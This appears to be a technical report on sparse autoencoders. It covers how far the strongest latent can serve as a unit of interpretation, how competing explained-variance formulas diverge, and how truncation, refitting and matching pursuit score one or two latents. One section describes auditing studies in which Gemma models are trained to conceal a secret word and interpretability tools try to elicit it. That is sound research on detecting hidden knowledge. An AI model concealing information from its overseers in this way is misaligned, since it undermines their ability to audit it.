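# The top-1 feature of a sparse autoencoder: how far it can be trusted as a unit of interpretation, and how explained variance is measured with few active features

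## Sparse autoencoders and the practice of reading the strongest latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers called an activation. The SAE learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. They can then use the directions active on a given token to interpret what the language model represents there.

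Researchers often look at only the strongest direction, which is convenient because it gives one label per input. Whether this is sound depends on how much of the activation that direction accounts for and whether its label is true. These two questions are easy to confuse, but a direction can do well on either one and badly on the other.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

A single neuron, which is one number in the activation, makes a poor unit of interpretation because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active,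 its activation alone doesn't show which of its triggers was in the input.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra ones overlap and interfere. The interference stays tolerable if few properties are present at once, which is plausible for text: any given sentence is about very little of what sentences can be about. On this picture an activation *x* is approximately

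$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction for property *i*, and $z_i$ is how strongly that property is present, which for most properties is zero.

An SAE estimates the $z_i$ and the $d_i$. Each unit *i* of its hidden layer is a latent, and $d_i$ is that latent's decoder direction; much of the literature uses "feature" for either. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept, by contrast, as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, described in ordinary language. Usually another language model supplies the concept for a latent by comparing texts on which the latent is strong with texts on which it is weak and proposing what the strong ones share. Calling a latent "the Byzantine Empire latent" links it to a concept, which is an empirical claim that can be wrong.

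### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with one row per latent. Each row is a pattern, and the multiplication gives each latent a score for how well the activation matches its pattern.

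A sparsity rule then discards most of the scores. The TopK rule, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

The ReLU rule keeps every positive score, and training penalizes the sum of the values so that few stay positive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) brought the JumpReLU rule to SAEs. This rule keeps scores above a threshold learned separately for each latent, and training penalizes the number of active latents. Under both rules, the number of active latents varies from token to token and researchers report its average (L0), whereas TopK fixes the number in advance (*k*).

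Last, the decoder adds up the surviving latents' directions, which are the columns of a second matrix:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small over a very large number of tokens. For a ReLU SAE the loss is $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on latent activations. Neither loss measures whether the latents match concepts, or what the language model goes on to do with the activation. If the latents have clean meanings and sensible effects, that is a by-product of training for a sparse and accurate reconstruction.

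A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have two numbers and the SAE three latents, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same three directions as its rows, and let the offset be zero. For the activation $(3, 2)$ the scores are 3, 2 and −0.2. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps the first two, and the decoder returns $3 \cdot (1,0) + 2 \cdot (0,1) = (3, 2)$, a perfect reconstruction. ReLU would keep the same two latents, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 2.5 would keep only the first. Someone who reads the strongest latent alone is in effect working with $(3, 0)$, which leaves a squared error of 4 out of a squared length of 13, or 31%. (Published scores of this kind, called explained variance, also take the mean of the activations into account.)

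Even the ranking of latents depends on a scaling convention. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that one can scale a latent's encoder weights down and its decoder direction up without changing the reconstruction. If the toy SAE uses ReLU, halving the first encoder row and doubling $d_1$ to $(2, 0)$ lowers the first score to 1.5. The output is still $(3, 2)$, but the second latent is now the strongest. Developers commonly hold every decoder direction to length one, and without some such constraint the values of different latents are not comparable.

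### Four latents that go by the name "top-1"

The top-1 latent usually means the latent with the largest value on a given input, and this report uses that meaning by default. Its direction is the one the SAE uses most heavily to reconstruct the activation. The input may be a single token, a sentence or a whole response. For a sentence or response, the result depends on how the researcher averages across tokens.

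Latents that are active on many tokens complicate this reading. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents active on over 10% of tokens than a rival design, and that these high-frequency latents tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000, but each is active so often that it has many chances to be the strongest. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the subspace spanned by such latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no such latents. So the strongest latent can reflect something real in the activation and still be hard to interpret from the texts on which it is active.

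Researchers can also start from a concept and check whether the SAE has a latent for it, which gives a different kind of "top" latent. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, covering properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and recorded the best result. The best-scoring latent need not be the largest on any input. Suppose that in the toy case the first number of the activation is 3 on all texts, while the second is 2 on legal texts and 0 on everything else. Latent 1 is then the largest on every input, but latent 2 detects legal text perfectly. Some latent always scores best, even if the SAE has missed the concept entirely, so the score matters as much as which latent achieved it.

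This kind of search needs a concept specified in advance, whereas people read the largest latent when they do not know what they will find. Peng and colleagues think this difference explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. They argue that the well-known negative results come from tasks where the concept to detect or steer towards is already known, and the positive results from tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

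One can also rank latents by their effect on the output. Gao and colleagues set each active latent to zero, one at a time, and compared the language model's scores for every possible next token before and after. They used this procedure, called ablation, to measure how widely the effects spread over the vocabulary, but it also identifies the latent that affects the output most. If the later layers of the toy network use only the second number, ablating latent 1 changes nothing, even though it is the largest latent.

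Finally, an SAE can have a single active latent because its developers trained it with *k* = 1. That latent is the dictionary's best single approximation of the whole activation. It differs from the latent left by truncation, which means training with a larger *k* and then discarding all but the strongest latent. For example, a *k* = 1 SAE trained on inputs like $(3, 2)$ can learn the direction $(0.83, 0.55)$ and reconstruct the activation exactly with one latent at a value of 3.6, but that latent combines the two properties that the *k* = 2 SAE represented separately.

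*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs generalise *k*-means clustering, which divides data into groups and replaces each point with the centre of its group. In a *k* = 1 SAE, each latent has its own region of activation space, and the SAE reconstructs every activation in that region along one line, instead of at one point as *k*-means does. Adding latents makes these regions smaller. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

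Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties A to D, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to both. SAEs are trained on squared error, which may not create the same incentive. Still, the example shows that a unit can have more than one meaning even when it is the only one active.

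### Sorting sentences of reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) use the largest latent as a classifier in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They want to list the kinds of reasoning step used by "thinking models", which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They took 430,122 sentences from answers to 12,102 exam-style prompts, averaged the token activations within each sentence, and trained TopK SAEs on the averages.

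These SAEs are very small by the field's standards, with 5 to 50 latents and *k* = 3. The researchers chose the number of latents to reflect how many reasoning steps they expected, and *k* to reflect their assumption that one to three steps characterise a sentence. A language model then wrote a title and description for each latent from 100 of the sentences that activate it most and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. Quality scores, also from language models, levelled off at 10 to 20 latents, and the researchers' final taxonomies have 5 to 15.

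For single tokens, the category is explicitly defined as the latent with the highest value when the thinking model's activation is run through the encoder. Sentence scoring also assumes one category per sentence, although three latents may be active, so the category is presumably the largest latent there too. The SAE was trained on sentence averages, but in the single-token case it receives the activation of just one token.

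Wherever the thinking model and the base model it was trained from disagree about the next token, the token's category selects one of a handful of vectors to add to the base model's activations, pushing it towards that kind of step. This closed roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models on mathematics problems when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. In a control on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, replacing the category the SAE selected with a random one reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Which latent is strongest therefore carries information about what kind of step should follow.

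That is evidence that the latent works as a signal, but much weaker evidence that its decoder direction is a cause. Venhoff and colleagues trained separate vectors to add to the base model instead of using the decoder directions, reasoning that SAEs find directions that explain variance, which may not be the directions that drive behaviour.

They also checked whether retraining produces the same categories. Across five random seeds of a 15-latent SAE, they could match 93.3% of latents between runs at a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), compared with the roughly 30% they cite for large SAEs. But cosine similarities between *different* latents of the same SAE were consistently near 1, so high that they stopped using the measure to test whether categories are distinct. If that also holds for the retrained SAEs, even latents for different categories could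 easily pass the 0.7 threshold, and the 93.3% is weaker evidence that the categories are reproducible than it seems.

The machine-written labels held up fairly well when a human annotator who had not seen them labeled 15 categories independently. The two sets of labels agreed fully for 8 categories, partly for 6, and not at all for 1. In one partial match, the annotator wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the language model had written "Applying Known Formulas". The same sentences support a label for their topic and a label for their function, and the latent gives no basis for choosing between them.

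### Looking for a secret word

A second study puts the strongest latent to a stricter test, because the latent can be checked against a correct answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a game modelled on Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile" or "moon", but never says it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it.

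The researchers applied a ready-made SAE with about 16,000 latents to layer 32 while the model wrote its hints. They averaged each latent's value over the response and ranked the latents by that average, whereas the reasoning study averaged before applying the encoder. They had already identified by hand the latent that best corresponds to each secret word, and they counted a guess as correct if that latent ranked first.

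| Measure, over 10 prompts per model | Strongest latent | Five strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, all responses | 12% | 35% |
| Models with at least one correct guess | 35% | 55% |
| Models whose most frequent guess was correct | 10% | 10% |

The strongest latent was not the one for the secret word in 88% of responses. The second column shows that the right latent was active but ranked second to fifth in 23% of all responses. A separate language model that saw only the hints guessed the word from 54.5% of responses, so the text revealed more about the word than the top latent did.

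Several latents corresponded strongly to "dance" and none dominated, so the researchers accepted either of two, 14269 and 3115. This is a reasonable way to score the experiment, but it means accepting that concepts and latents need not correspond one to one. The hand-made list came from people who knew the 20 words, so the test measures how highly a known word's latent ranks. Someone without the list would also have to recognise the latent from its label.

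Cywiński and colleagues suspected that overly general latents were crowding out the useful ones. To address this, a follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), scored each latent by its average value multiplied by $\log(1/p)$, where *p* is the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent that is always active scores zero, however large its value. In the Taboo game, the auditor, a smaller language model that makes the guess, received information on the 50 best-scoring latents instead of just one.

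In a first draft of the follow-up, the team trained the Taboo models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret so much that methods like the SAE looked "unrealistically effective". The final version used ten unrelated samples for every one about the secret. The original 20 models were trained only on game conversations, so even their 12% may be inflated.

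### What a reliable unit would have to do

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition: people can interpret when each latent is active, people can interpret its effects on later layers in a way that agrees with this, and the latents together explain a significant part of what the layer does. Anyone who reads an activation by its strongest latent alone puts more weight on a single unit, and needs more from it:

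1. It accounts for much of the activation. Otherwise the label, however accurate, describes a small part of what the network holds at that point.
2. It recurs when someone trains the SAE again on the same data with a different random seed. Otherwise the label may describe an accident of one training run.
3. It fits its label, so that the concept is present when the latent is strongly active.
4. It is active whenever the concept is present. This can fail while the label fits every example. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score. Each time the unit was active the word was there, but its silence did not mean that the word was absent.
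5. It affects the output as the label implies. Ablating a latent labelled "French" should make French words less likely as the next token, and should leave arithmetic alone.

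## How explained variance is calculated, and why the formulas disagree

Explained variance is the usual measure of how much of the activations an SAE accounts for. It equals one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean. A score of 100% means perfect reconstruction, and 0% means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean.

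Several formulas are called "explained variance". They usually give similar scores when an SAE reconstructs almost everything, but can differ by tens of percentage points when it reconstructs little, as often happens when only one or two latents are active.

### Four formulas and one example

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the activations, $\hat{x}_n$ the reconstruction of $x_n$, and $\mu$ the mean activation. Version A adds up the squared errors over all activations, adds up the squared distances from the mean, and divides once:

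$$\text{FVU}_A = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n - \mu\|^2}$$

Statisticians call one minus this quantity R². The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses this definition for its TopK SAEs.

Version B divides separately for each activation and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \frac{\|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\|x_n - \mu\|^2}$$

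Version C divides separately for each of the *d* numbers that make up an activation, and averages over those:

$$\text{FVU}_C = \frac{1}{d} \sum_j \frac{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \hat{x}_{nj})^2}{\sum_n (x_{nj} - \mu_j)^2}$$

Version D is version A without subtracting the mean:

$$\text{FVU}_D = \frac{\sum_n \|x_n - \hat{x}_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n\|^2}$$

In the earlier toy case, approximating $(3, 2)$ as $(3, 0)$ left 31% of the squared length unexplained. This is version D applied to a single activation.

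For example, an SAE might reconstruct the four activations $(10, 0)$, $(-10, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, whose mean is zero, with squared errors of 10, 10, 0.9 and 0.9, each along the activation's own axis. The error is then 10% of the squared length of each large activation and 90% of the squared length of each small one. Under A, the unexplained fraction is 21.8/202, so explained variance is 89%. Under B, it is the average of 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%, so explained variance is 50%. C also gives 50%, because the unexplained fraction of the variance is 10% on the long axis and 90% on the short one.

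All three formulas average the same kind of ratio, with different weights. A weights each activation by its squared distance from the mean, so the two large activations get 99% of the weight. B weights all activations equally. A can also be written as an average over dimensions, with each dimension weighted by its variance, whereas C weights all dimensions equally.

D agrees with A here, but only because the mean is zero. Add a constant offset of length 10 on a third axis, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly, and the denominator of D grows from 202 to 602. Explained variance rises to 96%, although the SAE is no better at telling the activations apart. Other small changes to the example separate the remaining formulas:

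| Change to the four activations | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 89% | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Constant offset of 10 on a third axis, with no error | 89% | 50% | undefined | 96% |
| Axes rotated by 45 degrees | 89% | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Each large activation occurs nine times | 90% | 82% | 50% | 90% |
| Extra pair on the short axis, 0.01 from the mean, squared error 0.01 each | 89% | −3,267% | 50% | 89% |
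| Extra pair on a third axis, 100 from the mean, squared error 100 each | 99% | 66% | 66% | 99% |

C is undefined in the second row because it divides zero by zero on the constant axis, so a program has to skip that axis or fail. A deeper problem is that C depends on which directions happen to be the neurons, and superposition gives little reason to treat those directions as special. In the rotation row, C moves by 39 points because rotating the axes mixes the long one with the short one, even though it changes neither the activations' distances from the mean nor the size of the errors.

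### The dispute over SAELens and SAEBench

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of tests for comparing SAEs. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, compared its scores with his own version A scores and got what he called "nonsense results". He traced the mismatch to SAEBench's use of version B, which SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, also used. He thought B less principled than A, and when he discussed it with Lucius Bushnaq, neither could think of a natural quantity that it measures.

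A commenter replied that B was probably a bug rather than a rival definition, because it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can easily be zero or close to it. In the fifth row of the table, two activations that lie almost exactly at the mean lower the average to −3,267%, even though their errors are too small to noticeably change the result of any other formula.

A commenter questioned whether SAELens used B at all, pointing to a line that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, as A does. Heimersheim answered that this sum runs over the numbers within one activation, and that a later line averages the resulting ratios over activations. He had the impression that people saw A and B as alternative definitions, neither of them a mistake. He contacted SAEBench's developers about switching formulas or offering both, and expected to do the same for SAELens.

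The commenter is right that B is not a fraction of the variance, but it does measure the average share of an activation that the SAE misses. That share matters to someone who reads tokens one at a time by their strongest latent. However, a few activations near the mean can dominate the average. The median of the same ratios would avoid this problem, and a histogram would also show how many tokens their strongest latent barely describes.

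It is often unclear from published descriptions which formula a score uses. SAEBench's 2024 announcement defines explained variance only in words, as the share of the data's variability that the SAE captures. The later paper, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), defines fidelity by mean squared error or by how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, an early report on SAEs by the developer of SAELens, describes dividing the mean squared error by the overall variance, which seems to be formula A.

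Anyone with the code can find out which formula it uses by scoring the four activations as a single batch. If the result is 89%, the formula is A or D, and adding the constant offset distinguishes them. If the result is 50%, the formula is B or C, and repeating the large activations nine times distinguishes them.

### When the formulas rank SAEs alike

A and D always rank SAEs in the same order on the same activations. Write $V$ for the average squared distance from the mean. The average squared length is then $V + \|\mu\|^2$, which gives

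$$\text{FVU}_D = \text{FVU}_A \cdot \frac{V}{V + \|\mu\|^2}$$

The factor on the right depends only on the activations, so it reduces every SAE's error by the same proportion. The reduction in percentage points is therefore largest for the worst reconstructions.

Heimersheim left out the mean when he first scored a k-means clustering of activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, then corrected the mistake and rescored the same reconstructions. In his logs for layer 4, the explained variance of a coarse reconstruction fell from 80.4% to 72.0%, while that of a much finer one fell only from 94.0% to 91.4%. Both results fit the equation with a factor of 0.70, which implies that the mean makes up about 30% of the average squared length in that layer. A commenter in the same thread, *StefanHex's Shortform*, tried to replicate the experiment and got 60% with their own formula and 72% with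 Heimersheim's original code, which also fits a factor of 0.70.

The factor is 0.78 in layer 3, so D is unreliable for comparing layers. A score of 85% under D corresponds to about 81% under A in layer 3 but 79% in layer 4.

A and B need not agree on the order. Let $r_n$ be the share of activation *n* that the SAE misses and $s_n$ its squared distance from the mean, with average $\bar{s}$. Then

$$\text{FVU}_A = \text{FVU}_B + \frac{\text{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar{s}}$$

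The covariance is negative when the SAE misses a smaller share of each activation far from the mean than of those near it, as in the four-point example. A then gives a higher explained variance than B. If the share missed is unrelated to distance, A and B are equal.

Heimersheim scored several SAEs both ways and found the two versions roughly proportional, though the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. He concluded that using B to compare SAEs makes little difference as long as everyone uses it. That seems right for SAEs that do well on the same tokens, but it can fail for SAEs that do well on different ones. Suppose a second SAE reconstructs the four activations with squared errors of 30, 30, 0.1 and 0.1. It scores 70% under A and 80% under B, while the original SAE scores 89% and 50%, so the two formulas rank the SAEs in opposite orders.

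Such reversals have more room to occur when few latents are active. A and B are both averages of the same shares $r_n$, so both lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If an SAE misses between 0% and 5% of every activation, A and B cannot differ by more than 5 points. With a single latent, the share missed may range from almost nothing on some tokens to almost everything on others, so the score depends heavily on the weights. If one SAE's strongest latents fit a few extreme activations and another's fit ordinary tokens moderately well, which SAE explains more variance can depend on the formula.

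### Scores below zero

Explained variance has an upper limit of 100% but no lower limit. Under A, it is negative whenever the sum of squared errors exceeds the sum of squared distances from the mean, so returning the mean would have given a smaller error. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that its FVU can exceed 1, although it typically falls between 0.1 and 0.5.

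A latent can have exactly the right direction and still give negative explained variance if its value is too large. Suppose an activation lies 10 from the mean along a latent's direction, and the SAE's reconstruction lies 25 from the mean in the same direction. The squared error is 15² = 225 and the activation's squared distance from the mean is 100, so explained variance is 1 − 225/100 = −125%. Refitting chooses new coefficients for the kept latents to minimize the squared error. If the mean is used as the offset, refitting can't give a negative score, because setting the coefficients to zero returns the mean, which scores 0%.

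Alongside FVU, Shabalin and colleagues report what they call variance explained, which they compute from the squared correlation between activation and reconstruction on each dimension. Unlike A, this score cannot be negative, because squared correlation is unaffected by the scale or sign of the reconstruction. If an SAE returns every activation at half its distance from the mean, the squared correlation is 100% but A gives 75%. If it returns every activation reflected to the opposite side of the mean, the squared correlation is still 100% and A gives −300%. Subtracting the paper's FVU from one therefore does not give its variance explained. The difference is particularly relevant to ReLU SAEs, because their training penalty pushes latent values towards zero, and squared correlation does not change when the reconstruction shrinks uniformly.

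Another, more literal way to calculate explained variance is to divide the variance of the reconstructions by the variance of the activations. According to EPFL's encyclopedia entry on the total sum of squares, the explained and residual parts add up to the total for wide classes of linear models, including ordinary least squares. They need not add up for an SAE. The SAE that returns every activation at half its distance from the mean has reconstructions with 25% of the original variance and errors with another 25%, so the two parts add up to only half of the total.

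### What a report of explained variance should state

Even with the formula settled, the score depends on several choices that papers often leave unstated.

The formulas differ in which mean the denominator subtracts. A program that processes data in batches may subtract each batch's own mean, which drops the variation between batches from the total. If each of two batches contains one large and one small activation from the example, the denominator falls from 202 to 101. With the same errors, explained variance under A drops from 89% to 78%. Subtracting a separate mean at each position in the text removes the differences between the positions' means. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) does this to study how similar activations are at different positions. At the embedding layer, where an activation is a token's vector plus a vector for its position, this removes the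 position vector entirely. Subtracting a single mean over all positions would leave the differences between positions in the total, and an SAE could increase its explained variance by reconstructing them.

The choice of tokens can matter even more. In many language models, the first token of a text has a far larger activation than the others, and this activation varies little between texts, so an SAE can easily learn to reconstruct it. The last row of the table imitates this by adding two activations at a distance of 100, for which the squared error is 1% of the squared distance. They raise A from 89% to 99%, although the reconstruction of the other four does not change. Researchers should therefore report whether they excluded the first token and any other very large activations, and preferably give the score with and without them.

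Whether normalisation changes the score depends on the kind used. Cagnetta and Acevedo also scale their activations so that the average squared length is 1. Dividing everything by a single number shrinks the errors and the distances equally, so A stays the same. After this centring and scaling, the mean squared error equals the FVU, and A and D coincide.

Whitening, by contrast, rescales each direction of variation separately until all have equal variance. In the four-point example, it gives the short axis as much weight as the long one, and A falls from 89% to 50%. Shabalin and colleagues whitened the activations of FLUX.1, a text-to-image model whose variance is largely concentrated in a few dozen directions. Without normalisation, their SAEs could explain more than 60% of the variance while over 99% of the latents were dead, meaning almost never active. They compared outputs in the whitened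 space during training but mapped the reconstructions back to the original space when using the SAE. Scores from the two spaces measure different things, so a paper that whitens has to say which space its scores come from.

Explained variance also depends on whether the reconstruction includes the decoder bias, the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues include it in their formula, but someone measuring what one latent contributes may add up decoder directions alone. In the example with the constant offset of 10, leaving out a bias that carries the offset adds 100 to every squared error, and explained variance under A drops from 89% to −109%. Including the bias causes a problem under D. With no latent active, the bias alone should score 0%, as it does under A, but it scores 66% under D.

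A latent can carry the offset instead of the bias. If a latent with a constant value of 10 does so, it is the strongest latent on all four inputs. Reconstructing the activations from it alone gives 66% under D, although a constant latent cannot distinguish the inputs. Training code can also treat the bias in more than one way. The example configuration in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to SAELens, has one setting for applying the decoder bias to the input and another for normalising activations.

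Finally, a report should specify how the coefficients were computed. An SAE's encoder computes them in one step, but one can also optimize them for each activation while keeping the decoder fixed. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that this raises the fraction of variance explained. Since the decoder is unchanged, such a gain shows that the encoder's coefficients were not optimal. They can be further from optimal when only one or two latents are kept, because the encoder learned to compute them for use alongside the latents that were removed.

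## Theory: what one or two latents can reconstruct

There are at least five ways to score how much of an activation one or two latents explain:

1. Truncation keeps the one or two largest latents of an ordinary SAE at the encoder's values.
2. Truncation with refitting keeps the same latents but optimizes their coefficients.
3. Greedy reselection discards the encoder. It picks latents one at a time, each time taking the decoder direction that best matches what is still unexplained. The standard method is matching pursuit.
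4. Training with *k* = 1 or 2 produces an SAE that never had more latents to work with.
5. Training for several budgets produces one SAE whose loss counts the error with few latents as well as with many.

Truncation, refitting and greedy reselection reuse an existing SAE's directions. The two kinds of training produce new directions, so any labels have to be written and tested again.

### The largest latent may not explain the most

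Suppose that the activations have mean zero, the SAE has no bias, and three latents are active, with directions $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b = (0, 1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ and values 3, 2.5 and 2.5. Together they perfectly reconstruct the activation $x = (3, 4.5, 1.5)$, which has a squared length of 31.5. The explained variance of a reconstruction of $x$ is $1 - E/31.5$, where $E$ is its squared error.

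| Latents kept | Encoder's values | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| *b* | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| *c* | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| *a* and *b* | 80.2% | 92.9% |
| *a* and *c* | 80.2% | 92.9% |
| *b* and *c* | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Latent *a* is the largest but explains the least. Latent *b* explains more because its direction is close to *c*'s, so it also covers part of *c*'s contribution. Refitting raises the coefficient of *b* from 2.5 to 4.5. This improves the reconstruction, but the coefficient is no longer a good measure of how strongly *b*'s concept is present, because 2 of the 4.5 come from *c*.

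The share of the variance that *b* explains also depends on the order in which the latents are added. Adding them in the order *a*, *b*, *c* raises explained variance by 28.6, 51.6 and 19.8 percentage points. If *c* is added before *b*, *c* contributes 51.6 points and *b* contributes 19.8. Only *a* has a fixed share, because it is perpendicular to the other two.

### The cross term

Both results come from one term in the squared error. If every direction has length one, keeping only latent *i* leaves an error of

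$$\|x - z_i d_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2 z_i (d_i \cdot x) + z_i^2$$

Since $x$ is the sum of all the latents' contributions, $d_i \cdot x = z_i + o_i$, where

$$o_i = \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

is how far the other latents push along direction *i*. Substituting this gives the explained variance of latent *i* alone:

$$\text{truncated: } \frac{z_i^2 + 2 z_i o_i}{\|x\|^2} \qquad\qquad \text{refitted: } \frac{(z_i + o_i)^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

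The cross term is $2 z_i o_i$. For *b*, the overlap $o$ is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, so the numerator is 6.25 + 10 = 16.25, and refitting adds another $o^2 = 4$. For *a* the overlap is zero. (If the SAE's own reconstruction is imperfect, $o_i$ also includes the part of its error that lies along $d_i$.)

The overlap can also be negative. For example, two latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and values 5 and 4 partly cancel, giving $x = (2.6, 3.2)$, with a squared length of 17. For the larger latent, $o$ is −2.4 and the numerator is 25 − 24 = 1, so it explains 5.9%. Refitting lowers its coefficient to 2.6 and raises the score to 39.8%. The smaller latent on its own scores −47%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct $x$ perfectly with all its latents even though its strongest latent alone is barely better than returning the mean. Truncation to one latent gives a negative score whenever $o_i$ is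 below $-z_i/2$.

Small overlaps between latents' directions can add up when many latents are active. If 128 latents have equal values and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.01, the other 127 together contribute 1.27 times as much along a latent's direction as that latent does. Overlaps of mixed sign would mostly cancel.

Gao and colleagues ran the encoder, held the full set of active latents fixed, and optimized only their values, without letting them become negative. This refitting tended to raise the values in ReLU SAEs, whose training penalty shrinks them, but not in TopK SAEs. However, even a TopK SAE may need refitting when only one or two of its active latents are kept.

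### Choosing the latents again

Finding the best few directions for an activation is a search problem, and an encoder replaces the search with a single quick calculation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls SAEs a "weak" method of sparse approximation. In one experiment in that paper, the researchers kept a trained decoder and replaced the encoder with a search algorithm, which let them test many limits on the number of active latents without retraining.

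Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder, both during and after training. The residual starts as the activation minus the bias. At each step, the encoder picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, uses that dot product as the coefficient, and subtracts the latent's contribution from the residual. This lowers the squared error by the square of the dot product. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that in ordinary SAEs, adding a latent is not guaranteed to reduce the error.

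In the three-latent example, the dot products are 3, 4.5 and 4.5, so matching pursuit starts with *b* or *c* and explains 64.3%. It then adds *a* and reaches 92.9%. If coefficients cannot be negative, the first latent that matching pursuit picks is always the best single latent in the dictionary, so truncation to one latent can match its score but not exceed it.

With two latents there is no such guarantee. In the cancellation example, matching pursuit gives the two latents coefficients of 2.6 and 2.56 and explains 78.3%, while the encoder's coefficients of 5 and 4 explain 100%. Matching pursuit falls short because it fixes the first coefficient before it considers the second latent. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting the coefficients of all the chosen latents after each step, and would reach 100% here. It can still miss the best pair, because it never drops a latent it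 has already chosen.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares search methods at the same *k*, using frozen decoders with 4,096 latents. Orthogonal matching pursuit appeared more robust than the two other methods. The paper suggests this is because real activations are not exact sums of *k* directions. Its error measure is a ratio of lengths, not squared lengths, and does not subtract the mean, so a 50% error on an activation corresponds to 75% explained under version D.

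An encoder could also give each latent the coefficient that would be best if it were the only active latent. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) does essentially this, after passing the activation through a learned linear map, and notes that this is the first step of matching pursuit applied to all latents at once. The largest latent is then the best single latent in the mapped space. But when directions overlap, the coefficients that are best for each latent alone are not the best for several latents together. In the three-latent example, these coefficients are 3, 4.5 and 4.5, and the latents' contributions add up to $(3, 8.1, 2.7)$, which overshoots and explains only 54.3%.

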